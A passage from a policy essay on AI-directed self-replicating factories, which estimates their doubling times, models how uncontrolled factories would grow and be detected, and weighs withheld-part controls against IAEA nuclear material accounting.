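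The study team found no contradiction in this, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts. If those parts are close enough to a finished machine, copying becomes trivial. The team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

The team wanted a factory that started from raw soil. It proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would mine its surroundings, expand, make products to order and eventually build more factories. The team therefore had to consider closure, the factory's ability to supply what it needs to copy itself, which the team took to include raw materials and assembly techniques as well as parts. Gaps in closure are hard to fill because any machine added to fill one has parts that the factory must also make. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory has to make all its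 components and every tool used to make them.

The factory also has to make enough of everything it needs to build another. Freitas (1981), who co-edited the NASA volume, called this quantitative closure. In the lunar design, the process for extracting aluminium used chlorine, which is very rare in lunar soil, so chlorine limited growth more than any other element did.

A single percentage for closure can therefore mislead. Builders of the RepRap printer called the parts they had to buy "vitamins", because the machine needed small amounts of them and could not make its own. Chips would probably be the hardest vitamin for an automated factory to replace. The lunar team allowed about 7 tonnes of its seed for equipment to make electronics. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines now weighs more than the entire seed, and a plant for advanced chips needs hundreds of other machines.

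### Estimates of the doubling time

On Earth a factory can buy what it cannot make, so industry could expand quickly even if no single factory had high closure. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly in two calculations that assume today's machines are directed by cheap, abundant AI.

The first estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 2.6 trillion dollars of value using 5.4 trillion dollars of buildings and equipment. At that rate they would need about two years to produce the value of their own plant, or 1.4 years if they reinvested continuously. Construction delays and the cost of replacing workers would lengthen this time. Running day and night would shorten it, and better management by AI might shorten it by a further factor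 of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would take roughly a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth 240,000 dollars a year. If it cost 100,000 dollars, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories build the robot, and to double the number of robots every five months, builders would have to finish new factories within weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation and suggests that a doubling time of months is possible.

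Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and put less weight on the second method. Their appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", so "about one year" is the middle of a wide range. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Binder uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His article for general readers refers to 402 industries, and the full calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), uses 398. A one-industry economy shows how the method works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and wears out *d* dollars of equipment, and that producing it takes *k* dollars of equipment. Whatever is left can go into new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of

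g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

With invented values of 0.50 for *a*, 0.05 for *d* and 0.75 for *k*, the economy grows at 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years. Binder adds the robots and computers that would replace the industries' workers, then solves the same kind of equation for all the industries at once. The solution is the fastest rate at which they can all grow together.

He gets a doubling time of 9 months if plants never stop, and 1.2 years if they run at the rate that manufacturers say they could sustain in a national emergency. Both figures account for costlier mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and both assume that the owners reinvest everything. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time is between 1.2 and 2.2 years. A less detailed calculation for other industrial countries gives similar results.

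These rates apply only once an economy has specialised in making machines, whereas today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the shift, assuming that nobody's consumption falls. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Energy output, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes the longest to double. With plausible delays and savings, it first doubles after four to five years, and the second doubling takes about half as long.

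| Estimate | What doubles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, value of factories | Robots and other machines | About 1 year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot's payback | Humanoid robots | About 1 year |
| Binder, everything reinvested | Output of a specialised economy | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Binder, some output consumed | Output of a specialised economy | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Binder, starting from today's economy | Energy output | 4 to 5 years at first, then about 2 |

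Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take 5.25 years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) instead of nine.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

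All these estimates assume that machines can do every job in industry. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this forecast in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities, but he accepts that slow growth is a reasonable forecast for anyone who doubts full automation will happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, similarly commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood".

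*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect that physical work will take a long time to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that grasping and walking, which people find easy, are harder to automate than chess or algebra. In the paper's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and the world's AI computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines could then take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92.

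The gap of 80 years depends entirely on those two assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the same ratio would give a gap of 23 years. The starting point is also much too low. The paper puts the whole world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10²² operations a year, but Binder's figures for a single server with eight AI chips imply about 10²⁴. A million such servers, two for each of the 500,000 workers they replaced, would meet the paper's threshold for the physical task, though this would be far too expensive today. The paper therefore gives no good reason to expect a delay of 80 years. The paradox is better supported, since humanoid robots still do only modest work in factories, and Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated later than cognitive work.

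Chips may be a more serious limit. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a very complex industry with long lead times, which may not be able to double every year regardless of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that expanding the industry's production could compensate for longer lead times. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. His tables measure inputs in dollars, which is a poor way to identify inputs that are cheap but irreplaceable.

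Other limits on growth look weaker. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could do it until output had grown twentyfold, assuming they could learn it. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that switched to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

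### One factory outside the regime

If one uncontrolled factory and its copies double in number every *d* years, there will be 2^(t ÷ d) factories after *t* years.

| Years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 181 | 13 |

Controlled industry may grow just as fast. Suppose it starts with 9,999 factories, so that the uncontrolled one is 0.01% of the total. With yearly doubling, there are 1,024 uncontrolled factories after ten years, but their share stays at 0.01% indefinitely, which looks like successful control. A weapon programme needs a certain amount of capacity, however large the rest of the world's industry is. If the programme needed 100 factories, it would have them after 6.6 doublings. Some purposes would need no growth, since SCOPE made centrifuge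 parts in one small workshop.

Inspections of each factory also become less frequent as legal industry grows. Inspectors who make 200 visits a year can see each of 200 factories annually. After five doublings there are 6,400 factories, and the same inspectors can visit each one only once every 32 years. A regime could charge a fee for each new factory to pay for more inspectors, but it would also have to rely more on sensors.

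The figure of 1,024 is probably much too high for a hidden factory using today's technology. Binder's doubling time of about a year describes an entire economy, with its own mines, smelters, power stations and chip plants. A single factory could grow that fast only if it could buy everything it did not make, and a secret owner would also have to hide its deliveries, buildings and electricity use. The calculation better fits a government that openly rejects the regime.

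### How early detection has to come

Growth makes uncontrolled factories easier to discover but harder to eliminate. Suppose that the authorities discover any given uncontrolled factory at a rate of *h* a year, independently of the others. By the time there are N factories, the chance that they have discovered at least one is

1 − e^(−h × d × (N − 1) ÷ ln 2)

If *h* is 1% a year and the factories double every year, the chance reaches 50% after 5.6 years, when there are about 49 factories. If they double every two years, it takes 9.3 years, but only about 25 factories exist by then. If better detection raises *h* to 5% a year and the factories double every year, the chance reaches 50% after 3.4 years, when there are about 11 factories.

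The authorities then need time to act. If they can shut down at most M factories and need R years between discovery and action, they must discover the factories within d × log₂(M) − R years, where d is the doubling time in years. With M = 100 and R = 3, the deadline is 3.6 years for yearly doubling and 10.3 years for doubling every two years. Being able to shut down twice as many factories extends the deadline by only one doubling time. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light 13 years before the 2015 nuclear agreement. A delay that long would leave no time for discovery with yearly doubling, and less than four months with doubling every two years.

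A country building up automated industry on a large scale would be easier to notice than one hiding a single factory. In Binder's model, the output of machinery and metals rises within months, while electricity output takes years to double. Inspectors should therefore watch machine building and metal production before power use, although watching them would not reveal a single hidden factory.

### Withholding a part

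Even a late discovery would be less serious if the factories could not multiply without outside help. A regime could try to ensure this with a withheld part, an input that the factories cannot make and must get from a controlled supplier. Suppose each new factory needs 100 units of the part, and an owner has 1,000 units when the supplier stops selling. The owner can build ten more factories. If the owner starts with one factory and the number doubles every year, growth stops at 11 factories after about three and a half years. Without the control, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years.

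A part that wears out is a stronger restraint. If a fifth of the units fail each year, 11 factories need 220 replacements a year, and without them the owner's industry shrinks. The supplier could also require customers to return each worn unit before receiving a new one, and could sell units for another factory only after inspectors had registered the site.

A small leak can defeat the control if legal trade grows fast. A factory needs 100 units to copy itself, so if smugglers obtain a fixed 500 units a year, the owner can add five factories a year, which is much slower than doubling. But smuggling may well grow along with legal sales. Suppose that 10,000 legal factories also double every year. They need a million units in the first year, and one uncontrolled factory needs 100. Both needs double annually, so the uncontrolled factories can grow at full speed if one unit in 10,000 leaks out.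 Export controls on ordinary machinery have not kept leaks nearly that low, as the missing Tsugami lathes show.

Making the part expensive would cause a valuable delay in growth but would not stop it. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not affect growth significantly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* shows a larger effect than this suggests. At today's factory hours, the doubling time would rise from about 1.2 years to just over two, and the number of copies after ten years would fall from about 270 to about 30.

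The control fails in several ways.

- Closure rises. Once the factories can make the part, the stockpile no longer matters.
- A substitute appears. An older type of chip may be good enough, just as aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. If the substitute lengthens the doubling time from 1 year to 1.25, there are still 256 factories after ten years.
- Engineers find a way to use fewer units. If a new factory needs 20 units instead of 100, a stockpile of 1,000 is enough for 50 factories.
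- Another supplier enters the market, or customers build up large stocks before the control begins.

Commercial incentives also favour higher closure, because most manufacturers would be glad to depend less on a single supplier even if they had no interest in avoiding controls. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes the Autofac, a small automated workshop that would make parts to customers' designs when it was not building a copy of itself. The paper treats reliance on complicated bought-in parts as a weakness of earlier self-copying machines, and aims to make the inputs as few and simple as possible. It also repeats an old observation that a machine shop can make any of its own parts, given steel, a machinist and enough time. An AI system that could do the machinist's job would remove the need for a machinist.

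A regime can resist this trend for a while by forbidding any general-purpose factory to make the withheld part. The best candidates for that part are now advanced chips and high-end motion controllers. Inspectors would then only have to show that a factory had made the part, whatever the owner's motive, as in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. The regime should also have independent engineers in a secure factory try every year to make the part or find a substitute, using the best available AI models. If they succeed, others may soon do so too. The part's remaining supplier would have great power over everyone else's industry, so it would need the kind of shared oversight that Urenco has.

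### Earlier proposals for nanofactories

People who expected molecular nanotechnology worked on similar controls long before AI-directed factories seemed likely. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, microscopic machines that could build products molecule by molecule and copy themselves. Nobody has built one, but the proposals for controlling them are useful because assemblers would be general-purpose fabricators with very high closure.

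The computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested that assemblers should not carry the instructions for building copies of themselves. In his "broadcast architecture", a central computer sends each step to all the machines at once, and they stop when the signal stops. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, gives each copy of itself a copy of the instruction tape. Merkle's machines are also simpler to build because they don't need a large memory.

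A factory directed by an AI model in a distant data centre would work in much the same way. The developer could stop it by cutting off access, as Anthropic did to all users of two models in June 2026. But this control is weaker for a factory than for a microscopic machine, which may have no room for a large memory. A factory has plenty of room for a computer, so if the model's files are available, the owner can install a copy on site and no longer needs the signal.

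The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler co-founded, drew up guidelines for developers after a workshop in 1999. Under these guidelines, replicators should not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. The suggested safeguards include expiry dates, audit trails, and making replicators depend on broadcast instructions or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. The vitamin is a withheld part, and the expiry date works like a machine licence that the maker has to renew.

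These guidelines were voluntary, and they deal better with accidents than with deliberate misuse. A replicator that needs an artificial vitamin cannot spread through a forest by mistake, but a skilled owner who wants it to spread can make the vitamin or redesign the machine. The guidelines also recommend limiting the ability to develop such machines to responsible organisations, but provide no way to enforce this.

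The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002, proposed a more centralised system. An international programme would develop the first nanofactory, a tabletop machine containing many molecular tools, and then widely distribute a restricted version that would make only approved products. Designers could create many products by combining ready-made blocks, each much smaller than a grain of sand, without controlling the underlying chemistry. Phoenix and Treder hoped cheap access to useful goods would leave most people with little reason to develop an unrestricted machine.

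Like the IAEA's fuel bank, their proposal offers the product so that fewer people want the technology to make it. Ready-made blocks might also suit automated factories. A factory that could only assemble approved modules, such as standard motors, frames and pumps, would be much easier to supervise than one that could cut any shape. It would also be less useful, and its owner would have little reason to accept the restriction if competitors had unrestricted factories. The proposal therefore relies on one programme being first and staying well ahead, which looks unlikely because American and Chinese companies are developing these factories at the same time.

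*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper from the University of Maryland in the late 1990s, is about rivalry between states. It supposes that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A state that started one generation late would face twice as many weapons as it had, so neither side could safely wait once it suspected the other of building up. The paper adds that any fully automated production system could in principle copy itself, although a system of ordinary machines would do so far more slowly.

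The slower pace would make ordinary factories much less destabilising. With a doubling time of one year, a month's delay leaves a country only about 6% behind, so governments would have time to check a rumour before responding. The paper recommends that states let treaty partners monitor their territory, to confirm that nobody is mass-producing weapons or preparing factories to do so. It also argues that this monitoring would be much easier to introduce in peacetime than after an arms race has begun.

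### Whether anyone could stop the build-out

Binder considers it "very hard" to stop automated industry altogether, because people could build it almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would take the business, and he expects national bans to fail for the same reason. In the Forethought interview, he also says competition makes it unstable for countries to choose slow growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives an example of two equal countries whose industry could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's production after two years.

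Even a small project could catch up quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* includes a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of a country's output into a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. A government that discouraged nearly all such investment would therefore delay that doubling by about seven years.

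The argument is persuasive against a permanent worldwide ban. Such a ban requires every government to give up a large gain indefinitely, and it fails if one capable country refuses. Governments have phased out some profitable products, such as the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers could sell substitutes for those, whereas nothing comparable would replace an industry that doubles every year or two.

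The claim that this could happen "almost anywhere" is weaker for the first years. Binder's simple model assumes that the automated sector can buy whatever it needs from the rest of the economy. A small country with plenty of ore and sunshine could not start if nobody sold it chips, controllers and machine tools, and developing all of those industries would take far longer than one doubling of the automated sector. The few countries that make these things could therefore slow a build-out elsewhere if they agreed to restrict sales and kept smuggling very low, but they could hardly stop one another from building.

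A non-proliferation regime could let owners build factories as fast as they liked, provided they registered each one and accepted inspection in return for the withheld part. Owners would then have a profit motive to comply, since leaving the regime would cut off the supplies they needed to keep growing. This incentive would disappear once an owner could make the part or a substitute, so inspectors would have to find any existing uncontrolled factories before then.

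## Testing whether factory controls could replace controls on nuclear material

A factory regime loses its strongest means of controlling owners once they can make the withheld part themselves. They would still need uranium, energy, a site and time to produce fissile material, no matter who built their machines. Present nuclear controls depend largely on those needs. One way to test how well these controls would work is to assume that any industrial state can make whatever equipment it wants at home.

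### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Inspectors could still count nuclear material, which is kept in few enough places to inspect closely. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility. The same effort spread over 100,000 factories would allow about an hour for each.

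Accounting is much weaker for material that a state has not declared. In 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

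Another 15 states had an old form of agreement for countries with very little nuclear material, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about them. Under the old text, a state does not have to send the agency an initial report on its material, and the agency cannot exercise its right to verify. This exemption did little harm while a nuclear industry took decades to build, but it would matter more if automated factories let a state build one in a few years.

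Inspectors can lose access to nuclear material they have already counted, as they did in Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect within one month whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (IAEA, 2025). Its inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of such uranium since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also don't know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). In September 2026, 15 months after the inspectors lost access, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026).

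Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The accounting still provided a clear warning because it showed how much uranium the agency can no longer see, which a log of factory output could not have shown.

Easy access to machinery would make such a gap more dangerous. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). A country that could quickly replace a destroyed plant would gain much more from a hidden stock of enriched uranium, and bombing would delay it much less.

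### Mines and conversion plants

A secret programme could avoid declared material by mining its own uranium. Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and some copper mines produce it as a by-product. Rich deposits are rarer, but a small weapon programme needs far less uranium than a nuclear power station.

Full accounting starts only around conversion, when a plant turns uranium concentrate into the purer forms that fuel makers and enrichment plants use, so it does not cover mining or ore processing. In 2015 the IAEA was considering an earlier starting point, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation. *Uranium Mining and Milling*, from the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, describes a survey of commercial processing methods to prepare for such a change.

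The agency has much rougher information about mines. States with an Additional Protocol declare where their mines and mills are, whether they are running and how much they could produce. Inspectors may visit to check these declarations and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs to collect traces of uranium, as the IAEA's *Uranium* describes. In Australia, one of the largest producers, they have visited an average of one active mine a year. An official quoted by the IAEA says the aim is "reasonable estimates of the scale of production". For a mine that produces 2,000 tonnes a year, an estimate accurate to within 5% could be off by up to 100 tonnes.

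Such estimates are adequate if a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant is hard to build. If a state could build one easily, the agency would have to rely more on controls at mines and conversion plants, and would need better measurements there. It would also have more mines to monitor, because automated industry would need large amounts of copper and other metals, and some of the new mines could produce uranium as a by-product.

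### Sampling, satellites and signs of intent

Environmental sampling would still work because nuclear material leaves traces whatever machine processes it. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. The IAEA later concluded that these sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the traces had lasted more than fifteen years. But the discovery came too late to stop the work, and the agency could not establish whether the material was outside safeguards. Inspectors also have to know where to take samples and get permission to go there.

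Specialists disagree about how easily satellites can find the sites. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Heat led analysts to Kangson, which is probably a secret enrichment site in North Korea. But Kemp writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect.

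The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant in Iran supports Kemp's view. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit, and the bombing then prevented the inspection. Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels, but by November 2026 nobody outside Iran had confirmed its location (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but not what is inside. If analysts have this much trouble locating a declared plant, they are unlikely to find an undeclared one reliably from images alone.

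Purchases have often been signs of intent. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and that they tracked the parts on the *BBC China* from the factory. An order for aluminium tubes also revealed North Korea's enrichment programme, and tube samples that North Korea later gave American officials carried traces of highly enriched uranium. American officials also cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of enrichment, but those tubes were for rockets.

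Automated factories would make this kind of evidence scarcer. A country that made its own components would place fewer foreign orders, although it might still have to buy unusual materials. Montgomery expects orders for certain metal powders to give warning, as orders for tubes once did. That would help only until the country could make the powders too. Intercepted messages and informers would still be useful, though there would be fewer informers.

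### Whether states would absorb the technology

Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, and something can go wrong at each: a state gets access to the technology, puts it into use, fits it into its existing systems, and then faces countermeasures from others.

Montgomery's main example is Khan's network. Khan stole incomplete and inaccurate plans for a centrifuge that its designers had already abandoned. The plans also lacked tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Pakistan dropped its own simpler project in favour of the stolen design. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan took six years to get a working centrifuge, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took an average of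 two. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems when they bought from Khan. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation, partly because the purchases exposed the buyers.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because companies and governments are adopting general-purpose AI anyway, so most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, whose hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force. They also expect AI to supply some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

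The reply is convincing on manufacturing skill. A factory that makes, tests and corrects its own products would remove much of the difficulty that Pakistan and Libya had. It would also weaken Montgomery's point about exposure, since a government with such a factory would not need a foreign network. But bad management, rivalry between agencies and weak motivation could still stop a programme. Montgomery thinks weak motivation helped keep Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and several others from going beyond early exploration.

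Kemp's research offers a different reason to doubt that factories would change everything. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and that most, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons. He therefore wants governments to concentrate on the security fears and desire for status that lead states to seek weapons. If he is right, export controls on equipment have for about forty years been a weaker barrier than their designers intended, and factory controls would be replacing a barrier that already mattered less than it seemed to.

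Kemp's findings don't show that equipment controls are worthless. He accepts that technical obstacles can add to the problems of a badly run programme, as they did in Libya. The countries he describes as showing restraint also had strong ties to the United States or no serious enemy. Automated factories would give the same capability to governments in much more dangerous situations.

AI may also help the plants that make nuclear material. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) describes industrial AI that predicts equipment failures and adjusts processes to improve output. It suggests that states could use both in nuclear plants if they had suitable data, and recommends controlling that data and the computing infrastructure because the algorithms are freely available. More efficient production would shorten a secret programme, but it would not stop inspectors from measuring the uranium that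 enters and leaves a declared plant.

### Whether AI will improve detection enough

According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Combining heat-sensing satellites with AI has shown early promise, but states disguise their sites, so fully automatic detection remains difficult.

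Searches of news reports have had less encouraging results. Montgomery cites a test at Savannah River, a US nuclear site, in which machine learning searched published articles for signs of nuclear weapon activity and missed known cases. He adds that AI can produce convincing false evidence, and that as satellites improve, governments learn which buildings attract attention. The test was published in 2021, and current models read text far better, so it is weak evidence of what today's systems would miss. Disguise and false evidence are harder to dismiss, because the people hiding a programme will have better AI too.

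Institutions may limit detection more than technology does. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing standards. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, complains that NPT members gave little attention to new detection methods at their 2025 preparatory meeting.

### Less time to respond

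Faster construction would give material controls less time to detect a secret programme, even if every control kept working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme needs four years to equip a plant and one year to produce enough material for a weapon, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 20% chance of discovering it each year. The chance that they discover it before the material is ready is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

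Now suppose an automated factory equips the plant in one year and makes twice as many machines for it, which halves the production time. The programme then takes a year and a half, and the chance of discovery falls to 1 − 0.8^1.5, or 28%. To restore it to 67%, the agencies would need a 52% chance of discovery each year.

In real programmes, mining, chemical processing, tests and work on the weapon itself also take time, and a government may move slowly to stay hidden. A larger plant might also be easier to notice. But the example shows that slowing the factories could give the other controls time to work, even if it never stopped a determined state.

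### Three kinds of automated industry

How much the material controls would have to do depends on who has the factories. The table compares three cases.

| Control | A few owners sell output as a service | Makers sell machines widely, with built-in limits | Many owners have self-expanding industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ownership | Works while the owners stay few | Gone | Gone |
| Customer vetting | Covers every order | Covers only the sale of the machine | Covers only sales to outsiders |
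| Usage logs | Useful against staff and customers | Patchy | Useful only at declared factories |
| Machine limits | Useful mainly against theft | Useful against theft and resale | Owners can leave them out |
| Withheld part | Keeps new owners out | Slows copying | Works until owners can make it |
| Left to material controls | Owner states and those they choose to help | The same, plus states that bought machines | Nearly every attempt, with less warning |

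In the first case, vetting works best because a customer never owns the machines and has to return for every order. Logs help expose a bribed employee or a false customer. These controls fail mainly when an owner's government wants to help another state obtain the bomb. Montgomery cites Matthew Kroenig's count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, so this danger is real. Material controls would still give some protection, because a recipient with no uranium outside safeguards could do little with the equipment. The United States and China, the most likely first owners, already have nuclear weapons, so accounting for nuclear material would matter most for their customers and allies.

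The second case resembles today's trade in machine tools, but with better locks on the machines. The locks would not stop a government from misusing a machine it had bought properly, and vetting a buyer at the time of sale is a poor guide to what it will want ten years later. Material controls would have to cover many more capable states than today, and inspectors would have fewer suspicious foreign orders to help them identify which states to inspect. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, material controls have already served a good part of this purpose for decades.

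If many owners had self-expanding industry, then once they could make the withheld part, other governments would have to rely on finding uranium, enriched material or an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and would have little time to do so. They would need access to mines in every country with such an industry and continuous monitoring of enriched material, and they would need to decide in advance how to respond if a state expelled the inspectors. A careful weapons programme could well finish before anyone acted, though material controls might still detect a careless one.

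### Replacing a control or adding one

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the difference between replacing material controls and adding to them. Of 100 attempts to obtain sensitive equipment from automated factories, vetting stops 80. Logs expose 10 of the remaining 20 in time to stop them, and machine limits stop five more, so five attempts succeed.

This assumes the failures are independent. A convincing front company might deceive both the people who vet the order and those who check the logs, and the parts it orders might look harmless enough to pass the machine's limits. If logs and machine limits each stopped only 10% of what reached them, 16 attempts would succeed.

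If the owner is the state that wants the weapon, all 100 succeed, because the same government runs all three controls. Adding more controls run by that government does not help.

Accounting for nuclear material fails in different circumstances from factory controls, because international inspectors carry it out. Suppose material controls catch 60% of attempts, regardless of who makes them or what happened at the factory. The table shows the share of attempts that would succeed.

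| Controls in force | Outside buyer | State that owns the factories | All attempts, if 10% come from owner states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory controls only | 5% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Material controls only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |

On these numbers, factory controls alone look better than material controls alone as long as owner states make less than about 37% of attempts and outside buyers make the rest. Success in the first years, when there are few owners, would therefore be a poor reason to relax nuclear material accounting, because once the factories had spread, it would be the only control that still worked on their owners.

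The 60% figure also depends partly on the state's wishes. A government can bar inspectors, as Iran has done, but not without being noticed, whereas a factory owner who leaves one job out of a log may give no warning.

Factory controls might eventually replace one part of the present system, the controls on dual-use machines. A licensing officer who now studies the accuracy of a milling machine might do more good by checking who receives a withheld part. Supplier states could stop controlling a dual-use item once buyers who were refused it could easily make it themselves. They could keep the controls on nuclear equipment proper, which burden ordinary industry very little.

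The IAEA has usually strengthened its system by adding to it, as it did with the Additional Protocol. When it later began to tailor its inspections to each state as a whole, it wrote that material accountancy and its verification in the field would remain "at the core" (IAEA 2014). Brockmann and Kelley similarly recommended several layers of oversight for 3D printing, involving governments, companies and universities.

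Adding factory controls could weaken the existing controls on nuclear material. Governments might pay for factory inspections by cutting the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, or accept them only in return for weaker nuclear inspections. Such a trade would be particularly bad for states without automated factories, which would lose protection against the states that have them. A factory regime should therefore have its own funding, and its members should agree that joining does not release them from any nuclear safeguard.

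The material controls also need improvements that would be worth making even if general-purpose factories never arrived. The agency could start full accounting before the conversion stage, and the states that still have the old exemption for small quantities could give it up. The hardest improvement would be agreeing on what happens when inspectors lose sight of highly enriched uranium for more than a month.
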